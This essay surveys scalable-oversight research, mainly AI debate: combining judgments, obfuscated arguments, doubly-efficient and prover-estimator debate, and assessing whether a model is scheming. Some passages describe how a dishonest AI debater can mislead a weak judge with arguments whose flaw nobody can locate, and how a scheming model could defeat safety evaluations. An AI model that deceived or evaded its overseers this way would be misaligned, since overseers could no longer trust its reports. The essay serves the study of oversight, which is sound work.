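Combining the judgments would be easiest if each statement depended on only a few others. Irving's counterexample is a list that starts with Barnes's description of a husky as a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf. The next few statements reword it slightly, for example by replacing "large" with "big", and the list then moves in small steps to "Tomatoes are usually red." Irving supposes that each statement has a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all the husky statements are true is also about 90%, because they are nearly equivalent.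 Adding the tomato statement lowers it to about 81%, because tomatoes have almost nothing to do with huskies.

The difficulty is that a neural network represents statements as points in a continuous space, so it can move gradually from one subject to the other and produce a great many statements on the way. Any statement can therefore be closely related to a huge number of others, and there is no small limit on how many it depends on. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that sorting the statements into separate groups would not work either, since a model could always produce one that falls between two groups.

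In practice the path is less smooth. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes an early sentence-generating network that produced "i can't do it" and then "i can do it" while moving between two other sentences. If *Z* asserted both, its probability would be zero. To avoid this, the model could attach a probability to each statement instead of asserting it, but that would make the whole guide even harder to score.

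Irving therefore suggests a weaker condition, the *n*-way assumption, that the probability of the whole can be computed from the probabilities of all groups of *n* statements. This allows every statement to depend on every other. For example, if the temperatures at a thousand weather stations follow a joint normal distribution, every station may be related to every other, but the joint distributions of pairs of stations are enough to calculate the probability of any overall pattern. Irving does not know how to do the corresponding calculation for statements in English, and apologises for how vague the idea is.

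Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought an ordinary debate might be enough. Suppose one debater claims Prior(*Z*) is 10⁻³⁰. This debater splits the guide into halves and gives the first a probability of 10⁻¹³ and the second a probability of 10⁻¹⁷ if the first is true. The opponent accepts the figure for the first half but says the second should be 10⁻¹¹, which makes the total 10⁻²⁴. They split the disputed half again and continue until the dispute is about a single sentence. Even with a billion sentences, this takes only about 30 rounds.

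The person then has to judge how likely that sentence is if everything else in the guide is true. In Shah's example, a debater says that "a husky is a type of dog" is 99% likely to be true and that nothing in the rest of *Z* materially changes that. Irving objected that a person can't easily check the claim about the rest of *Z*, and that the procedure seems to rely on the *n*-way assumption with *n* = 2. Shah replied that the debaters could quote from the rest of *Z* as they would from any large reference work. Irving answered that debate could work for some questions and fail for others, and that neither of them knew what a checkable debate about this question would look like.

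Irving's argument is the stronger one here. Splitting the guide in half finds the disputed sentence quickly, but the final question is still about the whole guide. Quoting passages settles that question only if a few of them contain everything that matters.

### Flaws that no small group reveals

*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that the *n*-way assumption is not literally true. A slightly stricter version of the example also makes the probabilities of the individual statements match. In each case below, a person rolls the die once and considers three statements about the result.

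| | "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" |
|---|---|---|
| Each statement alone | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any two together | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All three together | 1/4 | 0 |

Rolling a 1 makes all three statements true in the first case, but no roll does in the second. Yet every judgment about one or two statements is the same in both cases. Any two statements also look independent, since 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so a careful judge who tested every pair would find no connection and multiply the three probabilities to get 1/8, which is wrong in both cases.

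Larger groups have the same problem. Suppose someone tosses ten fair coins and makes one statement about each, saying that it landed heads. An eleventh statement says that the number of heads is odd. Any ten of these statements have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all being true, but all eleven can't be true together, because ten heads is an even number. If the eleventh statement says "even" instead, the probabilities for every group of ten or fewer stay the same, but the chance that all eleven are true becomes 1 in 1,024. A judge who could consider at most ten statements at a time couldn't tell the two sets apart.

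Real work can fail in the same way, often because several parts draw on one limited resource. Suppose the bus report states that electric buses cost £70 million more to buy, that chargers cost £25 million, and that the city can spend at most £90 million extra at the start. The city could still afford the plan if any two of these were true, but not if all three are. Or suppose three programs have each locked a file, and A is waiting for B's file, B for C's and C for A's. All three freeze, but any two would run without trouble, so a reviewer who tested them only in pairs would approve them.

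The report's mistake about grid connections is of a kind that is easier to catch, because comparing just two passages, 4.2.3 and the right one in chapter 5, reveals it. The 216 passages form 23,220 pairs, which would take 387 hours to check at one minute each. Models could check them with little compute. Checking every group of three would mean 1,656,360 comparisons, and the number grows quickly with larger groups.

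A model can also be inconsistent across separate conversations. Suppose different people ask it about each of 20 possible causes of a bus breakdown, only one of which can be right, and it gives each a probability of 10%. Each answer may sound reasonable, but the probabilities add up to 200%. Irving worried about a large-scale version of this, in which a model rates each part of a long chain of statements as likely when discussing that part. No single debate would cover enough of the chain to reveal the inconsistency.

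### What might be done about it

For errors of this last kind, Irving suggests sampling the model's probabilities from many places along the chain, estimating their total, and training the model to lower them if the total is too high. In comments added to the discussion, Evan Hubinger proposes letting a debater point out that the opposing model would have said something inconsistent in a different debate. For instance, a model might rely on one view of supply when asked about economic stimulus and the opposite view when asked about the minimum wage, and a debater could show the judge both answers. Hubinger admits that this does not help when the inconsistency is spread over too many answers to show a person.

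Shah listed three ways to deal with the failure of the *n*-way assumption itself. One is to find a reason why a model can't exploit the failure with misleading arguments. Another is to accept that it can, because a slightly wrong prior may do little harm in practice. The third is to let judges consider larger groups as models become more capable, so that a model is unlikely to find a misleading argument even if one exists. The coin example shows that larger groups don't remove the problem, but they may make it harder to exploit.

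Irving preferred a softer version of the first approach, with safety margins. An assumption can be slightly false without giving a very intelligent system unlimited room to exploit it. For example, computers round off decimal numbers, but some numerical methods guarantee that the resulting error stays small, whatever input an intelligent system finds. That guarantee comes from a mathematical proof, and nobody has one for groups of English statements. Irving acknowledged this, writing that researchers would first need to understand how the assumption fails, and he remained unsure that learning the prior would work at all.

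*Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests starting by classifying the patterns of dependence that make the assumption fail, as in the die example. Researchers could then try to prevent models from using arguments with those patterns, or prove that such arguments always have a much simpler rebuttal. In the budget example, the rebuttal is one line of addition, so a debater who noticed the problem could explain it easily. The author was unsure whether such detailed questions were worth pursuing when so much of the scheme remained speculative.

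In a reply to that post, Irving saw two possibilities. Either estimates from small groups are accurate enough for the available safety margins, or developers find a way to make a model act only on knowledge that people can interpret. The second option removes the need to measure the estimates' error, but it requires tools for reading a model's knowledge and gives up any knowledge that people can't interpret.

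### Combining evidence about safety

Bowkis and colleagues apply these concerns to a decision that overseers may soon face. Suppose AI systems write a large body of research on whether the next system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Someone has to combine this research into a single probability that the system is scheming before deciding whether to deploy it.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods assume one person can answer each subtask correctly, but some subtasks will still require judgments on which experts disagree. They also argue that the uncertainties in the answers are correlated, because the AIs doing the research may share weights and training data, the human reviewers may share biases, and the papers may share methods and assumptions. Debate was designed for deductive arguments, in which the conclusion follows if every step is valid. A safety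 assessment has to combine probabilities instead, and Bowkis and colleagues conclude that no existing method handles the correlations between those probabilities well enough.

They imagine ten papers that all give evidence against scheming but rely on the same theory of how models behave. Some invented numbers show how much the shared theory can matter. Suppose scheming and not scheming are equally likely at first. A system that isn't scheming gets a good result in each paper's test 90% of the time. If the theory is right, a scheming system gets a good result only 30% of the time. After ten good results, an overseer who treats the papers as independent evidence and takes the theory for granted puts the chance of scheming at 1 in 59,050.

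Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system also gets good results 90% of the time. After the same ten results, the chance that the system is scheming is about 1 in 6. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly change that, even if none of them contained an error.

The overseer can't always find such connections by comparing papers in pairs. Bowkis and colleagues note that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, as with the statements about the die. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to interfere with its own training, all the papers that assumed this was impossible become unreliable at the same time.

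One suggested remedy is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which uncertain claims depend on which others and how strongly. In the example, the theory would have its own node, linked to all ten papers, and the calculation would give 1 in 6. This is much better than multiplying the results as if they were independent. But the network contains only the shared assumptions somebody has noticed, and people still have to supply the 20%.

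Another approach is to give the overseer fewer things to combine. An AI system could pick out the most important papers, but the overseer would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having AI systems produce a few new pieces of research that capture what the larger body of work has found. A separate system would try to predict the original conclusions from the new research alone, and developers would reward the systems that produced it for making those predictions accurate. People could read the new research much more easily than the full collection. But if the original papers share a mistake, new research that predicts their conclusions well will probably repeat it, so the reward would have to include some check against evidence from outside the collection.

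## Checking one branch instead of every part

A person can judge the bus report without reading most of it if two AI systems disagree about it. Suppose one system wrote the report and defends it, while an opponent looks for faults. The opponent says the £20 million saving is wrong and picks one of the six chapters, chapter 4, then one of its six sections, 4.2, then one of that section's six passages, 4.2.3. Three such choices can reach any of the 216 passages. The person reads one page at each level and decides whether the depots' present grid connections can supply 300 chargers. Ought's Most Interesting Branch worked in much the same way.

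The table compares the time it takes to check one branch with the time two other procedures take. The times are based on a reading speed of 240 words a minute and 25 minutes to check one claim, as in *DeepFact*.

| Procedure | Pages read | Reading | Checking claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole report and give one verdict | 216 | 7 hours | None | 7 hours |
| Judge all 216 passages and the 43 pages above them, checking one claim in each passage | 259 | 8 hours | 90 hours | 98 hours |
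| Follow one disputed branch and check the claim at the end | 4 | 8 minutes | 25 minutes | 33 minutes |

Flat evaluation looks quick here only because the reader checks nothing. A reader who also checked one claim on every page would need 97 hours. Following a branch saves time because the reader skips 215 passages, and it saves more on longer reports. A report ten times as long takes 69 hours to read, but its tree has only two more levels, so following a branch takes about four minutes longer.

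The opponent would also have to quote the passage in chapter 5 about new grid connections, which adds two minutes. The overseer has time for additions like this, and could even have ten people follow the branch separately in less total time than one person takes to read the report.

### What the opponent has to do

If the report has one faulty passage and the branch is chosen at random, the chance of reaching the fault is 1 in 216. The procedure therefore depends on an opponent that can find a real fault and has a reason to point it out.

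Suppose 30% of such reports have a serious fault, and the opponent objects only to real faults. If the opponent finds 80% of the serious faults, a report it doesn't object to has an 8% chance of having one. If it finds only 10%, the chance is still 28%, so the overseer learns almost nothing when the opponent doesn't object.

Debate motivates the opponent by rewarding it for winning, but this also rewards it for misleading the judge. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound passages, a perfect report will contain about 11 passages that the judge would reject. An opponent that can predict these mistakes can win by pointing to any one of those passages. The defending system therefore needs a chance to reply, and the judge has to check the opponent's claim instead of trusting whichever system sounds more convincing.

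In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) list three requirements for the two systems in a debate, which they doubt are realistic: a proper incentive to debate, equal ability, and at least one truthful side. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the need for equal ability with Robert Moses, who never held elected office but gained great power in New York by placing a few phrases in laws that legislators passed without understanding them. It argues that a legislature needs an equally skilled "anti-Robert Moses" to read the draft.

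*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how good the opponent has to be. One model answered programming problems or visual puzzles, and a critic agreed or disagreed with each answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much higher the judge scored than when the first model argued for its answer with no critic. The score is the average of the judge's F1 on correct and incorrect answers.

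| Task | Answering model and critic | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance. In those pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked answers much less often after a critic's statement. In the other three, the critic was better at this than the judge, and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. With simpler instructions, the gain for the largest Qwen model was 7.3 points. Rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference.

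Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the experiment did not test a search down a tree because the judges could see each answer in full. It still suggests a check to run before relying on a single branch. An overseer can plant faults in some reports and measure how often the opponent finds them and how often the judge confirms them. The overseer should repeat the test for each new model, because *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* treats the chance of success as depending on the abilities of both the overseer and the system it oversees.

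### What debate can decide in theory

Irving and colleagues supported debate with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies questions by the computing resources needed to answer them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. For a question 100 symbols long, 100² is 10,000 steps, whereas a program that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would never finish in practice.

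If one system presents an answer with evidence and the judge checks the evidence directly, the judge can settle questions in the class NP. When the answer to such a question is "yes", there is a proof that the judge can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find. For example, a completed Sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution.

The same judge can use a debate to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needed exponential time. PSPACE includes everything in NP and, most theorists believe, much more. For example, it includes the question of whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A full proof would need a reply to every possible line of play. But two perfect players can settle the question by playing one game, and the judge only has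 to know the rules and count the score.

Irving and colleagues also give the example of counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims 78,499, with 41,538 in the lower half of the range and 36,961 in the upper half. Bob says the figure for the upper half is wrong. Alice splits that half in two and gives a figure for each part, and Bob picks the part whose figure is wrong. After about 20 rounds of this, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition at each split and test whether that number is prime.

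This depends on optimal play, meaning that each side always finds the best move, taking every possible reply into account. Bob has to know which half is wrong, and the obvious way to find out is to count the primes. If Alice had lied about only one number and Bob had to guess, he would have about a one in a million chance of reaching it. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob doesn't have to guess. Real models have limited computing power, and Irving and colleagues describe the result as only an analogy.

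"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only a few pixels, and two competing systems chose which pixels to reveal. The competition raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This shows that competition can select useful evidence. But the systems couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed, so the setting was much easier than a debate in words.

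### One step for a person to check

An honest debater with limited computing power might lose because it doesn't have time to answer a dishonest argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a form of debate that avoids this for some tasks. It limits the work of both the person and the honest system. The simplest version has three stages:

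1. One system writes out every step of its work. Where a step calls for human judgment, it predicts what a person would say.
2. The other system names one step that it says is wrong.
3. A person checks that step. If the step is right, the first system wins, and otherwise the second one does.

If the first system is honest, every step is right and the second system has no error to point out. If the first system's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and the second system can find it by doing the same work correctly and looking for the first step where the two differ.

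Suppose the work takes *T* steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of questions for people stays constant as *T* grows, and in this version it is at most one. The honest side needs at most on the order of *T* log *T* steps of computation. For a million steps, log *T* is about 20, so the honest side does at most about 20 times the original work, up to a constant factor. The dishonest side loses even with unlimited computing power.

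The method is meant for documents such as legal contracts, where one misplaced comma can cost millions and a lawyer would otherwise have to read every line. The system can also produce its own solution with a step-by-step argument for it, and the same kind of guarantee then applies to checking that argument.

People don't always agree, so a second theorem covers human answers that vary at random. Suppose a system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude studies with clear flaws. It predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in one study. If its opponent objects, a group of people judge the study, and the prediction stands if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

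The amount of work now depends on *K*, the sensitivity of the final result to small changes in people's answers. If every answer's probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result shifts by at most *K* points. The number of human answers grows with *K*², and the honest side's computation grows with *K*² *T* log *T*. The method saves human effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*.

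A constant number of human answers can also be large. With the constants in the published protocol and *K* = 1, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million human answers, because the protocol has to measure what share of people agree, accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. A better proof might greatly reduce this number, but the theorem describes how the amount of work grows, not how much a real project would need.

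People answer these questions only during training. Once the system is in use, the overseer trusts its output unless the opponent objects, so the system and its opponent must both predict human judgments very accurately. The theorems also don't cover cases where people are consistently wrong about some questions, and they apply only to work that a person could have checked in full with enough time.

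*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read. If one side writes out a calculation with a million simple steps, the other can identify any step with about 20 binary digits. The judge reads those, then the step's result and its two inputs, about 23 digits in total. The paper proves that for essentially everything debate can decide, the number of digits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and nobody has yet shown that it holds for debates between real models.

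### Following a dispute through several levels

Doubly-efficient debate saves the person's time, but an AI system still has to write out all its work in steps small enough for a person to check. It may work in much larger steps. For example, it might detect in one step that a depot's grid connection is too weak, while a person would need to go through the power demand of every charger.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the 2023 work and how to extend it, describes a recursive version. Suppose a piece of work has *T* large steps, and each expands into *T* smaller ones that a person can check. Writing everything out would take *T*² small steps. Instead, one system writes out only the *T* large steps. Its opponent picks one, the first system expands that step into *T* smaller ones, and the opponent picks one of those for the person to check. The systems write out about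 2*T* steps in total.

With *k* levels, full expansion takes *T*<sup>*k*</sup> steps and a single path takes about *kT*. If *T* is 1,000 and there are three levels, full expansion takes one billion steps and a single path takes about 3,000. At one second per step, full expansion takes about 32 years and a single path takes about 50 minutes. The person checks only one step in either case, so the recursion mainly saves work for the AI systems.

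Being able to check only one branch depends on the opponent knowing which large step to pick. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains that recursive debate can fail when neither side can tell where the error is.

### Conclusions that survive a few errors

An opponent that can't locate an error can still pick branches at random. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, work out when this is enough. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a question support a conclusion, and lists 66 that she says do. If her claim about the majority is false, at most 49 papers support the conclusion, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim.

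If Alice says that only 50 papers support the conclusion, a single error could overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

The number *ρ* measures sensitivity. At each level, Bob has at least a 1 in *ρ* chance of picking a false subclaim if the claim above it is false. If the top claim of a tree with *d* levels is false, a random path therefore has at least a 1 in *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> chance of reaching a false leaf. A tree with three levels and 99 branches at each node has 970,299 leaves. If *ρ* is 4, a random path has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false leaf, and 191 paths give a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is far fewer checks than reading every leaf would take, though many more than checking just one branch.

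The saving disappears when a conclusion needs every part, because *ρ* then equals the number of branches. If every node in the bus report needed all six parts below it, Bob would have to try 216 random branches for a 63% chance of finding one faulty passage. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers, so either Bob or the judge has to do the work.

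Banning sensitive arguments makes sense for a policy report. A city should be cautious about a £20 million saving that one £30 million mistake could wipe out, even if nobody has found such a mistake. But the rule would also reject many sound mathematical proofs, because they depend on every step.

If a conclusion can survive some errors, the overseer may not need an opponent. Chen and colleagues show how one system can prove its result to a person who checks only a sample of the human judgments behind it. The system must commit to its answers in advance, and further tests based on methods from cryptography check that it used them correctly. Suppose a conclusion holds whenever no more than 5% of the answers are wrong. If more than 5% are wrong, the conclusion might fail, but a random sample of 59 answers has at least a 95% chance of including a wrong one. Random checks work well for widespread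 errors, such as when a report often exaggerates its sources, but they are a poor way to find one bad passage. A sample of 59 passages from the bus report would include 4.2.3 only 27% of the time.

### Whether the checkable steps exist

All these methods rely on the assumption that the work can be broken into steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* defends this assumption with the extended Church–Turing thesis, according to which a Turing machine, a very simple theoretical computer, can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. The AI system's work and human judgment are both computations, so it should be possible to rewrite the work in steps that a person can judge, with at most a polynomial increase in length.

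According to the post, even a polynomial increase in the number of steps can be far too much. If the AI system takes a million steps and the human version takes the square of that, a person reading one step per second would need about 32,000 years. The increase may be large when, for example, a model has learned a quick rule from its training data, but the only justification people could check would cover much of that data. The size of the increase is the main reason for exploring one path through the longer version.

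The thesis also does not guarantee that there are steps that give reasons for an answer, which an overseer needs. A person can check any multiplication inside a neural network, so in one sense its work already consists of checkable steps. But checking all of them would show only that the network produced a certain answer, not that the answer is true.

### Making judgment cheaper

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that people focus too much on actions that nobody could ever understand. He considers it more typical that a person could understand any single action after a long investigation, but the AI system takes too many actions to investigate them all. In that case, scalable oversight means getting better judgments for the same cost, or equally good ones for less.

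On this view, a developer has to decide how much human time to spend on each action. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on verdicts about 10,000 reports like the one about buses. At 2,000 hours per working year, reading every report would take 35 years of work, judging every passage would take 490, and following one branch in each report would take less than three. The time available for each report also depends on how many verdicts training requires. If more capable models learn from fewer examples, developers could spend much more time on each one.

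Shlegeris also distinguishes how many judgments a budget allows from how long each one takes to arrive. An AI agent that needs approval before it acts may sit idle. Following one branch takes little human time, but its steps have to happen in order. With 216 people available, a city could have every passage judged in about the same half hour, but this would take nearly 200 times as much human time.

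The view fits the Bun rewrite, which one person could have read in about a year, and the theorems about doubly-efficient debate, which cover only work that people could check with enough time. One of the paper's authors replied to Shlegeris that the view describes the "purest quantitative situation for debate". The PSPACE result covers more, but only for debaters with unlimited computing power. The case that these methods reduce the work of judging is therefore much stronger than the case that they let people judge things they could never have judged otherwise.

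### Training on feedback about short pieces

Another way to save human time is to train a model with feedback on short pieces of its work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested that hierarchical reinforcement learning could help with this. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its actions, and in the hierarchical kind, a high-level part sets goals that a low-level part tries to achieve.

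In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Yan and Lipton analyse this mathematically. In their example, the high-level part of a model chooses the arguments for a long essay, and the low-level part writes each one out. People can give reliable feedback only on pieces below a certain length, so they can judge an outline or a single argument but not the whole essay.

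Yan and Lipton prove that when people give numerical scores, scoring the short pieces is enough. With a standard learning method, the average gap between the model's essays and the best it could write shrinks with the square root of the number of essays, so a hundred times as many essays makes the gap about ten times smaller. The errors of the separate pieces add up instead of multiplying. To achieve this, the training gives a large bonus for completing the assigned argument. Otherwise, the model might write an elegant paragraph that the rest of the essay can't build on.

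Feedback on short pieces may not be enough if people only say which of two pieces is better. In an essay, for example, a person can say which of two paragraphs better argues the point about air quality, and which of two others better argues the point about cost. Neither answer shows which argument the essay should include, so people may also have to compare outlines.

A person comparing outlines can judge them by the arguments the model would currently write, or imagine that it will write every argument perfectly. Imagining perfect arguments is easier, because the person doesn't need to know how good the model is at each one. But the model then learns more slowly, because one part of its error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of short comparisons instead of the square root. Ignoring constants, 10,000 comparisons reduce that part to 10% if the person imagines perfect arguments, and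 to 1% if they judge by the model's current ability.

The result supports training on parts, but it generously assumes that someone supplies good goals and that the model can achieve each one. Yan and Lipton limit the length of the piece a person scores, but the score can depend on everything written before it. A person scoring the passage about new grid connections in chapter 5 could notice that it contradicts passage 4.2.3 if they had read the earlier chapters, but the reading would take more than four hours.

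## Arguments whose faulty step nobody can find

An opponent in a debate can be certain that a conclusion is false and still not know which branch of the argument contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They ran into it in 2020 while testing debate with people as both debaters and judges.

### Debates about physics

The debaters argued about physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a train on a circular track. Judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which was meant to select careful readers who could not solve the problems themselves. Each debater supported an answer with answers to subquestions, and the other debater could object. The debate then moved to one of the disputed subquestions, and this repeated until it reached something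 the judge could decide.

Barnes and Christiano fixed several weaknesses. Dishonest debaters, for example, would make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited them. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and question that copy later, without telling it how the debate has gone. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement answered instead.

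The researchers found no fix for obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics problem they were studying, and the only way to find the mistake was to check every node. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could do better.

Their recipe is to support the wrong answer with a subclaim that sounds relevant and has about a 50% chance of being true. An example from formal logic shows why this works. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, *F*, and picks a statement, *A*, that is as likely to be true as false. The argument has two steps:

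1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together they prove *F*. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So the mistake is in step 1 if *A* is false and in step 2 if *A* is true. Neither debater knows whether *A* is true, so neither knows which step to attack.

The debater then supports each step with two more, using a new 50% statement each time. There is still only one mistake, but after ten rounds it could be in any of 1,024 steps. An honest opponent who is certain that *F* is false can say only that each step has a 99.9% chance of being right.

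Barnes and Christiano also give an example with prime numbers. A fast test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says that the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that no range contains an actual factor. To say which range does contain one, the opponent would have to find a factor, and a common form of encryption depends on how hard that is. The dishonest argument probably wouldn't fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that searching for factors is much harder than checking a proof that the test works. The physics arguments are more worrying because they have no such obvious warning sign.

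### Why a judge can't reject them all

A judge who refused to accept any long argument that a single mistake would ruin would also reject many honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about the physics problems as trees. With less than half of each tree expanded, there were already about 30 nodes. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between a probability of nearly 100% and one of 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which is too much to expect from someone who doesn't know physics.

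Suppose two arguments have 1,000 steps each. One is sound, and the other has one wrong step that neither debater can locate. In both cases, one debater says the argument is fine and the other says it contains a mistake somewhere. If the judge checks ten steps at random, the sound argument always passes, but the flawed one passes 99% of the time. A judge who initially thought an argument had a 50% chance of being flawed would still put the chance at 49.7% after it passed. To have a 95% chance of finding the mistake, the judge would have to check 950 steps.

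The judge could learn more from the opponent's failure to name a mistake if there were good reason to think the opponent would have found any that existed. In an online discussion of the work, a reader suggested that the honest debater could argue that the other side's whole approach was suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that it would always work. After years of solving similar problems, an expert may distrust an approach only because it feels messier than the usual one, and that feeling is hard to turn into an argument a layperson can check.

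Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably reveal a flaw, either because the argument is short or because its conclusion would fail only if many steps were wrong. In complexity theory, this reduces the questions debate can settle from the class PSPACE to the class MA, where "yes" answers have proofs short enough to write out in full and check with the help of random choices. They had hoped debate would also work for arguments far too long to write out. They believe many important decisions have no argument that is short or robust enough.

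They think amplification has the same problem, even though it has no dishonest debater. An overseer may split a question into subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer. Barnes explained in the discussion that the resulting tree of subquestions can lead to a wrong answer and still look like a good tree that leads to the right one. Sometimes the overseer can tell them apart only by examining the whole tree.

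### When every answer is "unknown"

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses a simple model of what people and AI systems know to describe the problem. It represents human judgment as an oracle, which answers any question in one step with "yes", "no" or "unknown". A second oracle represents the AI system, which knows everything the human knows and more. Each of the second oracle's answers expands into a longer series of steps that a person can check.

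Suppose Alice, the first debater, writes out 1,000 large steps, each of which expands into 1,000 small ones. Recursion saves work only if Bob, the second debater, knows which large step to expand. But Alice can choose large steps for which even the AI oracle answers "unknown". She then fills in the answers herself and gets exactly one wrong. To be sure of finding the error, Bob has to expand all 1,000 large steps into a million small ones, which is as much work as writing out the whole argument.

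### Asking a debater to solve similar problems

One proposed remedy is to test whether Alice can solve the kind of subproblem that her argument depends on. In the prime-number example, Bob can choose two secret primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of Alice which range contains a factor of the result. He knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy gets it wrong, Bob can continue the debate with this question and win. Otherwise, he has to pick a step from Alice's original argument.

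Bob must be able to create a problem to which he already knows the answer, and Alice must be unable to distinguish it from the problems in the debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows that this is not always possible. Its example uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled string that nobody can turn back into the input. If Alice claims that she can find an input for a given string, Bob can test her by choosing an input and computing its string. But suppose she claims that she can solve proof-of-work puzzles, in which the solver receives a text and must find something to add to it so that the function turns the combined text into a string with a special form. Bob can create a puzzle with a known solution only by solving it himself.

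The post also considers allowing debates only about families of problems in which each problem and its opposite are about equally common. Bob could then pick a possible solution at random, and if it didn't solve the original problem, it would solve the opposite one. This restriction would be too demanding for an honest debater, because a problem can be easy when its opposite is hard. For example, finding out whether a network has a route between two points that is shorter than a given length is easy, but no known method can efficiently determine whether it has a route longer than that length that never visits the same point twice.

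A reader raised the simpler objection that the fresh copy of Alice could answer "I don't know". The reply conceded that this would count against Alice only if Bob's problem was as hard as the ones in her argument, and that nobody knew how to state this condition usefully. The remedy may work for some kinds of problem, but it is not a general solution.

### Asking for probabilities instead of a mistake

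*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents a protocol in which Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and no longer has to find the mistake.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says whether Bob's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
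3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. A program uses Bob's probabilities to draw "true" or "false" at random for each subclaim, then works out whether the main claim would be true.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

Alice first receives a small reward that depends on how well Bob's opening estimate agrees with her answer. In each later round she receives

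*w* × *s* × (*outcome* − *p*)

where *p* is Bob's probability for the current claim. The outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false, and comes from the program's draw or, in the last round, from the person. If Alice said that Bob's probability was too low, *s* is 1, and if she said it was too high, *s* is −1. If she said it was about right, *s* is 0 and she receives nothing. The weight *w* grows by a fixed factor every round, so the human judgment at the end counts most. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

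Suppose Alice truthfully claims that electric buses can cope with the city's winters. Everyone has agreed to accept this if at least four of six trials in cold cities succeeded, and all six did. There is only one round of splitting. The opening reward is at most 0.25, the program's check has a weight of 0.5, and the person's judgment has a weight of 1. The table shows how much reward Alice gets on average.

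| Bob's estimates | Opening reward | Program's check | Person's judgment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the claim and for every trial | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20% for the claim, then 100% for every trial | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 20% for the claim, then 60% for every trial | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

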